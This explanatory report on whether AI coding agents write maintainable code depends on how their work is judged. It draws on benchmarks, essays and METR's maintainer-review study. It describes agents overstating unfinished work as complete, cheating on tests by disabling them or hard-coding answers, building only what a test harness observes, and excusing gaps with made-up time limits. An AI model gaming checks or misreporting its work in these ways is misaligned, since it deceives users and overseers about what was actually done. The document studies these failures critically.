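# Code quality of AI-written software: maintainability and apparent functionality under different evaluation pressures

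## What maintainable code is, and how judging code can change it

A program should do what somebody asked of it, and another programmer should be able to change it later without breaking it. Programmers check these two qualities by different means. Both matter for the growing body of code written by coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little or no human input. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, count these agents as the third generation of AI programming tools, after code completion and chat. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent plans, writes code, runs it and revises it until it reaches a stopping condition.

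People who work with coding agents report that an agent writes code others can maintain when reviewers are going to check it, but that the same kind of agent writes messy code when performance alone earns the reward. These are separate claims, because an agent that wrote messy code everywhere would support the second and refute the first. Someone who looked only at that agent's scored work could easily believe both. Showing the full pattern requires comparing the same agent's code on similar tasks that differ in how somebody judges the work.

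"Performance" is also ambiguous. It can mean a score, usually the share of tests that a program passes, or it can mean running speed, which the international standard for software quality (ISO/IEC, 2023) places under "performance efficiency", the capability to work within set limits on time, throughput and resources. The two put different pressures on code. Programmers sometimes make code messier so that it runs faster, for example by merging several functions or writing out a loop's steps by hand. Messiness does not raise a test score, so if an agent writes messy code while optimising for tests, the likelier explanation is that tidying would not have raised its score either. A finding about agents that optimise for speed therefore does not automatically hold for agents that optimise for tests.

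### Correct code and maintainable code

The standard defines functional correctness as the capability to "provide accurate results when used by intended users". Researchers rarely measure this directly. Instead, they run tests and treat the code as correct if it passes them all. Tests are short programs that give the code known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

The same standard, as reproduced by the software-architecture site arc42, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. Borg and colleagues start from a plainer definition, that someone other than the original author should find the code easy to reason about and modify. An ordinary test suite measures none of the five parts into which the 2011 edition of the standard divided maintainability, which Borg and colleagues list as modularity, reusability,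 analysability, modifiability and testability.

Code can be correct but hard to maintain, as an invented example shows. A delivery firm charges a base price for each of five types of parcel and adds 10% for fuel. Here are two Python functions that compute the price.

```python
# Version A
FUEL = 1.10
BASE = {"letter": 2, "small": 5, "medium": 8, "large": 12, "pallet": 60}

def price(kind):
    return BASE[kind] * FUEL

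# Version B
def price(kind):
    if kind == "letter": return 2 * 1.10
    if kind == "small":  return 5 * 1.10
    if kind == "medium": return 8 * 1.10
    if kind == "large":  return 12 * 1.10
    if kind == "pallet": return 60 * 1.10
```

Both versions pass a test suite that checks the price of each type. When the firm raises the fuel surcharge to 12%, a programmer has to change one number in version A but five in version B, and must first work out that all five represent the surcharge. If the programmer misses the line for pallets, the firm undercharges for pallets until somebody notices. This duplication is a nuisance in a ten-line program, but it leads to bugs when the copies are spread across a dozen files.

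Coding agents do produce code like version B. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 combinations of model and set-up to extend a small C++ function, `add`, to handle four types of number. Seventeen wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The alternative was a template, a single definition that works for any type and needs no edit when another is added. Both designs passed every unit test, but only the template passed a further check on the code's structure. This case is debatable, since four one-line functions are easy to maintain and many reviewers would accept them. But the gap recurred across the benchmark's 21 small tasks, where 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed all the functional tests and failed the structural check. The 483 include results that did not work at all. About 175 passed both kinds of check, so more than a quarter of the results that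 worked had a structural fault.

How maintainable code is depends on which change comes next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks in stages, including one to build a tool for searching source code. The tool has to search only Python files at the first stage, then also JavaScript and C++ at the second, and Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version faces rewrites at both later stages, which a general interface between the search and the language would avoid. If the project had ended at the first stage, that interface would have been wasted effort. Judging maintainability therefore always involves guessing about future changes, and competent reviewers can guess differently.

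They depend on the maintainer too. The evidence so far suggests that untidiness that would slow a person down still matters when agents do all the later work on a code base. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a case in which a human's code and an agent's code both passed the tests for a first task. An agent then attempted the same follow-up change on each version, and it succeeded on the human's but failed on the agent's.

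### Three routes from the judge to the code

A maintainer decides which changes enter a code base and usually first sees new code in a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss before anyone merges it. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists three reasons for this practice: catching bugs early, improving changes through discussion, and keeping a record of what changed and why. This discussion is called code review. A reviewer reads the changed lines, so they can see the five copies of 1.10 in version B and send the change back.

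Automatic scoring measures only what the program does. It generally relies on hidden tests, whose source the agent cannot read but whose results it can sometimes see. In *SlopCodeBench*, the agent sees neither the tests nor their results. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), some agents could run a suite of 222 hidden tests while they worked and see each test's name and whether it had passed.

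Test results also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes behaviour that received a high score, called the reward, more likely. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the agent's change passes all the specified tests, both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software agents. Its own method gives partial credit, with more weight on the tests that few attempts pass. Versions A and B of the price function receive the same reward under either scheme. Developers could also reward readability. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, lists it with correctness, efficiency and security as aims that a reward function can quantify.

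Judging can thus affect an agent's code through the reward used in training, the prompt's description of the judge, and the checks the agent can run while it works. The training reward changes the model before the agent sees the task. The prompt leaves the model unchanged but may include, for example, a statement that a maintainer will read the code or that only the score counts. Running a check gives the agent a result that it can try to improve with each edit.

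Each route needs its own experiment. A researcher can test the effect of a reward by training two copies of one model on different rewards and giving both the same prompt. Testing the effect of the prompt means keeping the model fixed and changing only the sentence about the judge. Testing the effect of runnable checks means keeping the model and task fixed and changing only whether the agent can run the tests. People who say that agents write better code "when reviewers will check it" seldom specify which of these effects they mean, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Orlanski and colleagues found that prompts asking for good code produced cleaner first versions, which then deteriorated about as fast as code written without those prompts. Because they tested instructions about quality, their result does not show what a different training reward would have done, or what would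 have happened if the prompt had mentioned a reviewer instead of asking for good code.

Explanations that move from one route to another deserve the same caution. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes work that looks finished but is sloppy or incomplete, and attributes this mainly to badly designed training rewards. That may well be right, but the author inferred it from using the finished models and did not compare training runs. Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study whether training on test results produced the behaviour in their own experiment.

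The routes are also hard to separate in practice, because researchers who give an agent a test suite to run usually mention the suite in its instructions too. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, however, the agent's instructions mentioned the tests but the agent never ran them. It built a genuine but incomplete library, much like the agents that had no tests. This hints that running the tests mattered more than being told about them, though a single run is weak evidence.

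### Messy code, falsely working code and cheating

The two-part claim is about messy code that works. Complaints about coding agents often mix this problem with code that only appears to work and with deliberate cheating on tests, but an agent could be prone to any one of the three without the others.

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives a clear example of messy code. Doernenburg, a software developer, was using an agent to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Requests to GitLab can include an access token, but it is optional. The agent had written functions that required a token, and the compiler rejected a call that might not have one. The agent fixed this by adding `?? ""` to the call, which substitutes an empty string when the token is missing. Every other call to the function would have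 needed the same addition. The proper fix was to mark the token as optional by adding one question mark to the function's declaration. The agent's version ran, but it used an empty string to mean "no token", which later programmers would have had to discover for themselves.

Doernenburg calls the episode an anecdote, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now several generations old. But the episode does show a problem with testing the part of the claim about reviewers. Doernenburg noticed the bad repair and directed the agent to the good one, so the final code was clean because a person intervened. Anyone who compares merged, reviewed code with raw benchmark output may credit the agent with the reviewer's work, even if the prospect of review didn't change how the agent wrote.

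An experiment by Ma and colleagues produced an example of code that only appears to work. They asked agents to write a reusable library for displaying data tables in web pages. Tests can exercise such a library only through an application that uses it, so the agents also needed a small demonstration program. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 passed all 222 tests, but its demonstration program used its own copies of the code for selecting, sorting and resizing instead of the library's. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The tests had not checked the library code that customers would use for these features.

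It is sometimes hard to tell messy code from code that only appears to work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent's change that passed its tests, and so appeared to work, but fixed only the symptoms those tests exercised. On a later task about weekday ranges, 8 of 10 tests failed with an undefined-name error in code that had nothing to do with weekdays.

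Cheating means getting the score by defeating the check. A cheating version of the price function might recognise the inputs that the tests use and return stored answers, or the agent might rewrite the tests. Redwood Research reports an instance from a task whose only aim was to raise a number. Several agents worked on it in parallel, and one got a much better apparent result by blatantly cheating. Another model, asked to merge the approaches and describe their differences, did not clearly flag the cheating but acknowledged it immediately when asked.

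Ma and colleagues argue that the agent with the unused library was not also cheating, though this is debatable. They reason that a correct library would have passed every test and the agent could not read the tests, so there was no faulty measure to exploit. They don't call it reward hacking for the same reason, although it would fit the broader definition, which covers any high reward that an agent gets in a way the designers did not intend. Their evidence about motive is mixed. One agent wrote in its notes that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was knowingly pursuing the score. But its closing message described a complete library, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may not notice the gap between what they report and what they have built. The finished code would look the same either way, so showing that an agent cheated deliberately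 requires a record of how it worked.

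## Collecting and weighing first-hand reports

The claim about coding agents comes from people who use them, so the easiest way to start checking it is to collect their accounts. Some come from AI researchers describing their own work, some from experienced programmers writing up a case study, and some from evaluators who read the code behind a benchmark score. Few of them have watched the same agent work both for a reviewer and for a score, so anyone collecting these accounts should note which of the two situations each one describes.

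### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay from April 2026 is one of the most detailed accounts. It is mainly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Greenblatt used in an unusual way. The tasks were often very hard or hard to check, and many were not ordinary software engineering. Agents often ran unsupervised for long stretches in an orchestrator, a program in which one agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to others. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks to see far fewer problems.

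In one episode, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish. The program also had to allow interruptions at several points. The agent wrote a plan to make and test these changes. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. It didn't implement any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed.

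In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, and it removed only some of them, again without mentioning the rest. Anyone who took over the program after the first attempt would have found two versions of most functions, one of them unused.

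Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" because, across many kinds of task, the agent tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects the pattern comes from a mix of habits that training rewarded, and doubts that the agents are deliberately sabotaging anything.

The essay also describes cheating, including the parallel run in which the agent cheated to raise a number. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and a shortcut was similar to something the agent would legitimately do. For example, an agent building a software exploit (a program that attacks a system through a security flaw) may reasonably simulate one stage of the attack while it works on another. Some agents then presented mostly simulated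 results as full successes. Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but began setting more cheat-prone tasks around the time the newer model came out, so the difference may come from the tasks.

This account supports the score-only half of the claim less than it first seems to. Greenblatt complains mostly of unfinished and misdescribed work, and says little about whether the finished code was tidy. The problems were also worst where automatic checking was difficult, whereas the claim is that problems arise where only an automatic score counts. The agents did respond differently depending on who judged their work. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they often made excuses, such as nonexistent time limits, but they responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing.

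Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. The forecast is about tasks as hard for the models of April 2027 as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.6, so a newer model doing well on the old tasks would not be enough to confirm it. Greenblatt also thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

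### Newer models

Evidence from the following autumn suggests that overselling, at least, persisted. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, that were small enough for each model to handle all at once. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, even though the researchers counted a file as seen if one distinctive line of it appeared in the agent's results. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, seeing every file in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53.

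These were reviewing tasks, so the results do not show how the models write code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same habit in programming work. It classes 235 of the unfaithful claims it analysed, or 69.3%, as overstating success. One agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list of domains. It changed one form, checked that the program built, and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A collector should therefore never accept an agent's closing message as the record of what it did.

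Anthropic gives five examples of Claude Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers, and labels three "ignored correction" and two "fabrication". Anthropic chose them to illustrate shortcomings, so they can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen.

### The nearest thing to the full contrast

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist came closer than Greenblatt to comparing the two conditions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist used the same model almost every day, found it very good at software design, and could not recall seeing it cheat. nostalgebraist's proposed explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks like a graded exercise.

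Several times, nostalgebraist set up a loop in which a model proposed a solution, saw its score and tried to raise it. The models focused too heavily on the score and found solutions that raised it without serving its purpose. Often the score came from another model applying written criteria. In those cases, nostalgebraist removed the score, gave the first model the criteria and told it to treat them as a description of what was wanted. The new solutions were much closer to the real aim, though perhaps slightly worse by the original criteria.

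This comparison is more informative than a story about two unrelated projects because it keeps the task roughly fixed and changes how the judging is presented to the model. However, the improvement was in how well solutions served their purpose, and nostalgebraist does not report whether any code became more maintainable. The second version removed both the score and the repeated feedback, so either could have caused the improvement. By nostalgebraist's own description, the evidence is anecdotal and unsystematic.

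Replies to the essay disagree about what ordinary use is like. One commenter objected that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. In response, nostalgebraist found this plausible and said the behaviour depends on context. Another commenter gave Sol and Claude Opus 5 the same loosely specified programming tasks. Sol ignored large parts of the instructions and reported that it was finished after 30 minutes, while Opus 5 took 90 minutes and produced something much closer to usable. This commenter and nostalgebraist formed opposite impressions of Sol from different tasks and prompts, which is a reason to distrust general verdicts on a model based on one person's use.

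In the essay, nostalgebraist also interprets Greenblatt's examples differently. He regards the behavior as a reflex because it continues even after a user has made clear that it is unwelcome. An agent acting on reflex would oversell its work to both a reviewer and an automatic scorer. Training might have instilled the reflex, but changing the judge on a particular task would do little to remove it.

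### Programmers who read the code closely

In two detailed case studies, programmers who closely supervised agents found plenty to complain about in the agents' code. This suggests that agents don't always write maintainable code when a person is going to read it.

Doernenburg, whose agent had substituted an empty string for a missing access token, ran the CCMenu experiment more than once. The first attempts used Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the coding tool Windsurf, and a later one, written up in January 2026, used Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. An agent proposed an unnecessary cache and could not explain why. One wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. Agents also rebuilt web addresses in several places when functions for this already existed, often leaving out an option those functions provided for testing. The new code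 worked in these cases. Doernenburg found the code from Sonnet 4.5 better and used Claude Code regularly from then on, but still judged it "by no means high quality code".

*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, published on John D. Cook's website in August 2026, describes similar trouble with newer models. Its author used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mostly to write Python. The agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as the job needed. In one session it took half an hour to produce a few hundred lines, and the author then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. It let files grow past 10,000 lines and wrote functions that took 10 to 20 arguments. It also wrote slightly different versions of the same helper function in different parts of a program.

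When the same author asked GPT-5.6 on its "Ultra" setting to look hard at a difficult design problem, it produced a good design that matched the problem well. The model was capable of better work, so at least some of the mess came from its default behavior.

In both case studies, the programmers read the code and the first drafts were still messy, which counts against the simplest version of the reviewer half of the claim. But the drafts are consistent with a narrower version, that an agent writes more carefully when it expects a review, because neither author describes telling the agent that a reviewer would judge its code.

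fffej, in *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, supplies the opposite half. A model added nineteen features to a program in a loop, starting each round by asking what to add next. It ended up with a "God class", a single unit of code that has taken on far too many jobs. fffej believes that a human reviewer would have noticed by the third or fourth round and restructured the program. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about the reviewer. The case study does not show whether the model would have written the class differently if it had expected a review.

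### Evaluators who read the code behind a score

Benchmarks provide better evidence about score-only work, provided that somebody reads the solutions. *SlopCodeBench*'s lead author, Orlanski, read those written by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus tended to copy and paste, so its programs sprawled, while Codex tended to add too many layers of abstraction. Both wrote "god functions", the equivalent of fffej's overloaded class. In an earlier post, Orlanski examined a function of more than 140 lines. It looped over a list of rules, filtered the list and then looped over it again, and it repeated the code for recording a match in several branches. Reading code this way can identify what a maintainer would need to fix, but it can't establish whether the score caused the mess, because there is no reviewed version to compare.

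A smaller example shows how pursuing a score might make software harder to maintain. In *Agents are Bad at Writing Agents*, cjlludwig had Claude Code improve another agent, whose output included the commands a person needs to try out a software project. Automatic checks looked for the right commands. When a check failed, Claude Code added a rule to the other agent's instructions to include `npm i`, the installation command for projects that use Node, which runs JavaScript. The check then passed, but the rule was wrong for every other type of project. Each such patch adds a special case that the next maintainer has to deal with.

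Expert readers can also disagree about the same code. In February 2026, at least two people with long experience of compilers examined a C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written. Chris Lattner, writing for the software company Modular, was impressed and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but also thought that several design choices pointed to "optimization toward passing tests" at the expense of general abstractions. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Lattner calls the flaws "informative rather than surprising". *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), published on Shape of Code, is by someone who has written components of several industrial compilers. After reading the code for a few hours, this reviewer found it surprisingly well organised, with heavy use of abstractions. Both reviewers may be right about different parts of the code, but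 a collector who had found only one of the reviews would have come away with a misleadingly firm verdict.

Some benchmarks produce code that would be suitable for judging quality, but without a published judgement of it. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original source. They can check their work against visible tests, and hidden tests count towards the result. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Its overview of the benchmark covers correctness, time and cost, but does not assess how readable or maintainable the rebuilt programs are. The gotree run shows that an agent could keep extending its own large program for 14 hours,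 but test scores do not measure how hard such a program would be for another maintainer to change.

### What a usable report must record

A first-hand report needs to identify the model and version, since Doernenburg's opinion changed between two versions of Sonnet. It should describe the task and give the prompt word for word. It must also record what information the agent had about how its code would be judged, including whether the prompt mentioned a reviewer or a score and which tests the agent could run.

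Finally, the report should state who read the code and whether they knew that an agent had written it, because that knowledge can affect how they read it. Shape of Code describes finding the compiler well organised, suspecting at first that the agent had copied it from existing compilers, and searching for matching comments without finding any. A reader who believed that a respected colleague had written the code might not have checked. Blinded review, in which readers do not know who wrote the code, guards against this.

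The table applies the list to two of the better-documented episodes.

| What to record | Doernenburg: the optional token | Redwood Research: the asynchronous conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude Sonnet 3.5, in Windsurf | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Add GitLab support to CCMenu, with the relevant code shown | Convert an unnamed Python program and allow interruptions |
| Prompt | First request given almost word for word | Summary only, plus one follow-up question |
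| What the agent knew about the judge | No record | No record |
| Who read the code | Doernenburg, who knew an agent wrote it | Greenblatt, who spot-checked it and knew an agent wrote it |

Doernenburg's report gives enough detail for another programmer to attempt something similar. Greenblatt's does not, though it says more about how the agent described its own work. Neither report establishes how the agent understood its work would be judged, and the claim depends on this. The request that Doernenburg reproduces mentions neither reviewers nor tests, but coding tools add standing instructions that could mention either. Greenblatt guesses that the agent was reluctant to alter the existing tests or make them fail, which would mean that it was treating them as the standard for its work. Collectors should ask for the full transcript, including the tool's standing instructions, because it could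 fill part of this gap.

### Why the two kinds of work are hard to compare

Even with complete records, reviewed and score-only tasks would be hard to compare, because people do not assign them at random. Reviewed tasks tend to be smaller and more ordinary, and somebody usually supervises them closely. People are more likely to let an agent work unsupervised toward a score when the job is large and a program can check the work.

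A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay describes using coding agents with and without supervision. When the commenter watches the agent, the results are usually good. When they write a few hundred tests, tell the agent to continue until all of them pass, and return hours later, the agent reports success. They then find, for instance, that Codex or Claude has disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded answers for 10 others. The difference they report is in cheating rather than messy code. They also say that they give frequent instructions and correct whatever they dislike while watching, so the agent may have had the same tendencies in both cases but less chance to act on them under supervision.

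Run length could produce the same pattern even if the kind of judging had no effect. Greenblatt noticed Opus 4.6 starting to skip work after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and a short task for a reviewer would finish long before then. The agent could therefore look diligent on short, reviewed tasks and careless on long, scored ones. Comparing reviewed and scored tasks of similar length would remove the difference in length, and so would giving the agent the same long task under both kinds of judging.

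Published reports also over-represent striking failures. A programmer is more likely to write about four hours spent untangling an agent's code than about forty routine changes that caused no trouble. A post can establish that something happens, but not how often. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every run, including those in which the agent read all the files. Someone collecting reports can partly avoid it by asking contributors for every task they gave the agent in a particular week, even the dull ones.

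Close reading, on the other hand, makes reviewed work look worse. Doernenburg noticed the empty-string repair by examining a fix that compiled and ran. Someone who only wanted a working application would have accepted it and had nothing to report. The absence of messy code from reports on score-only work therefore doesn't show that the code was clean. Contributors can reduce this bias by saving the agent's first version from both reviewed and score-only tasks, before anyone corrects it, and having the same person read both.

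## Asking maintainers to review code that passed its tests

Maintainers already decide whether code is good enough to enter a project, so researchers can ask them to judge an agent's code the same way. If maintainers review only code that passed its tests, their rejections reveal problems that the tests missed. They can also notice faults that automatic measures of structure tend to miss, such as a fix that ignores how the rest of the project handles similar cases.

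A researcher can run such a study in five steps:

1. Give agents real issues, which are bug reports or feature requests from a project's users, and keep the patches (sets of edits) that pass the tests.
2. Remove anything that identifies who or what wrote each patch.
3. Mix in patches that people wrote for the same issues and that the project really merged.
4. Ask maintainers of the project to accept each patch or request changes, and to give their main reason.
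5. Divide the acceptance rate for the agents' patches by the rate for the human ones, because reviewers sometimes reject good work.

### A study with four maintainers

METR used this procedure in a study released in March 2026. It took issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, and recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The models' test scores were similar on these 95 and on the full set, so the sample does not seem unusually hard or easy.

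The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human ones. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's existing benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts of passing patches for the five models total 265, so the 296 probably include 31 failing patches that maintainers reviewed as a separate check.

METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It didn't tell reviewers who had written each patch, though they knew that some were written by humans. They could still have guessed, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the projects' history. Reviewers also saw the same issue several times with different patches. METR checked whether this made them harsher or more lenient and found no sign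 of either.

The reviewers either accepted each patch or requested changes. When they requested changes, they chose a main reason: the patch did not fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. They also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The reviews differed from normal practice in two ways. The projects' usual automatic checks were not available for the old versions of the code, so METR told reviewers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been prompted to write proper ones. This favoured the agents, since some maintainers would normally reject a patch for missing tests alone.

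### Adjusting for reviewers' noise

The reviewers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), even though the projects had merged all of them. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they must have rejected several they considered nearly ready. An agent's raw acceptance rate therefore reflects the reviewers' strictness as well as the quality of its code.

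To allow for this, METR expresses each acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, the adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

METR uses these numbers as an illustration, and they are not results for any model. An adjusted score of 50% means that reviewers accepted the model's patches at half the rate they accepted human patches. They would still have merged the model's work on only 34% of issues. The adjustment doesn't change test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

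The division assumes that noise in reviewers' decisions lowers the acceptance of agents' patches and human patches in the same proportion, which may be wrong. If reviewers recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low. People also usually get feedback and revise their work before a project merges it, whereas each agent had a single attempt. METR therefore says it is not comparing AI and humans under equal conditions.

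The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

After adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

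Those two gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. Adjustment raises the agents' overall acceptance rate from 23% to about 33%. METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise. If the true human baseline were 55% or 81% instead of 68%, the average gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so the imprecise baseline affects the size of the gap much more than its existence.

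The calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. But the 31 were not a random sample, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes some of the benchmark's tests as so narrow that valid solutions can fail them, which would make METR's estimate of the gap too large. OpenAI also found that material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training. A model trained on the original fix may produce a patch closer to the one maintainers merged, so the gap could be larger on unfamiliar issues.

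METR also asked whether the gap was growing, which would suggest that AI developers were improving test performance faster than the other qualities maintainers want. The table gives the results for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores.

| Data | Gap, in percentage points | Growth in the gap, in points per year |
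|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but METR calls the evidence that it is growing weak. The main estimate is that the gap grows by 9.6 points a year, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR leaves out GPT-5, the estimate falls to almost zero relative to its error. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to narrow.

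### What the maintainers objected to

Many of the rejected patches either failed to fix the issue despite passing the tests or fixed it but broke something else. These rejections show that the tests were incomplete. Only the rejections for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards, are evidence about messy code that works. Messy code was probably more common than these rejections suggest, because a patch that was both wrong and messy could be counted only under wrong behaviour.

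The mix of reasons for failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63.

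GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for a task on which the model has a 50% chance of success. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers, while GPT-5's was 39 minutes by tests and 2 by maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length, and trusts only the finding that tests greatly overstate the horizon. Still, two agents with nearly equal test scores can evidently differ a good deal in what a maintainer will accept, so assessing a particular agent requires having its own code reviewed.

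### The smaller study that came first

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an earlier attempt with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on the whole task.

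One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's code returns early if a certain count is zero, but the line above sets that count to the length of a list plus one, so it can never be zero. The check does no harm when the program runs, but the next programmer will have to spend some time working out that it is useless.

The March 2026 study covered 95 tasks and five models, used real maintainers, concealed who had written the patches and added the human baseline. Its higher acceptance rate does not show progress since the August study, because its human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. Its reviewers also ignored missing tests, a fault that would have disqualified all four of the August study's passing patches.

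### Turning maintainers' standards into a repeatable grade

Review by maintainers is slow, and researchers have to arrange it again for every new model. The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is already several generations old. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, avoids this repetition in its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers write down their standards once, in a form that a program can apply to any number of patches.

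For the first version of FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The maintainer's criteria cover whether the patch works, avoids breaking anything, passes the project's formatting checks and stays within the scope of the task, and whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

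The grading method depends on the criterion. Ordinary tests check behaviour. The grading program checks the agent's own tests by running them on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Limits on which files and how many lines a patch may change catch needless rewriting. For qualities such as readability, a language model scores the patch against the maintainer's written description. Another language model can adapt the tests when a valid solution merely uses different names from the ones they expect.

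The maintainer labels each criterion as a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. A model's overall score can therefore be lower than the percentage of its patches that a maintainer would merge, but never higher. For example, if half of a model's patches fail a blocker and the other half each earn 90%, the model scores 45%, although 50% of its patches passed every blocker.

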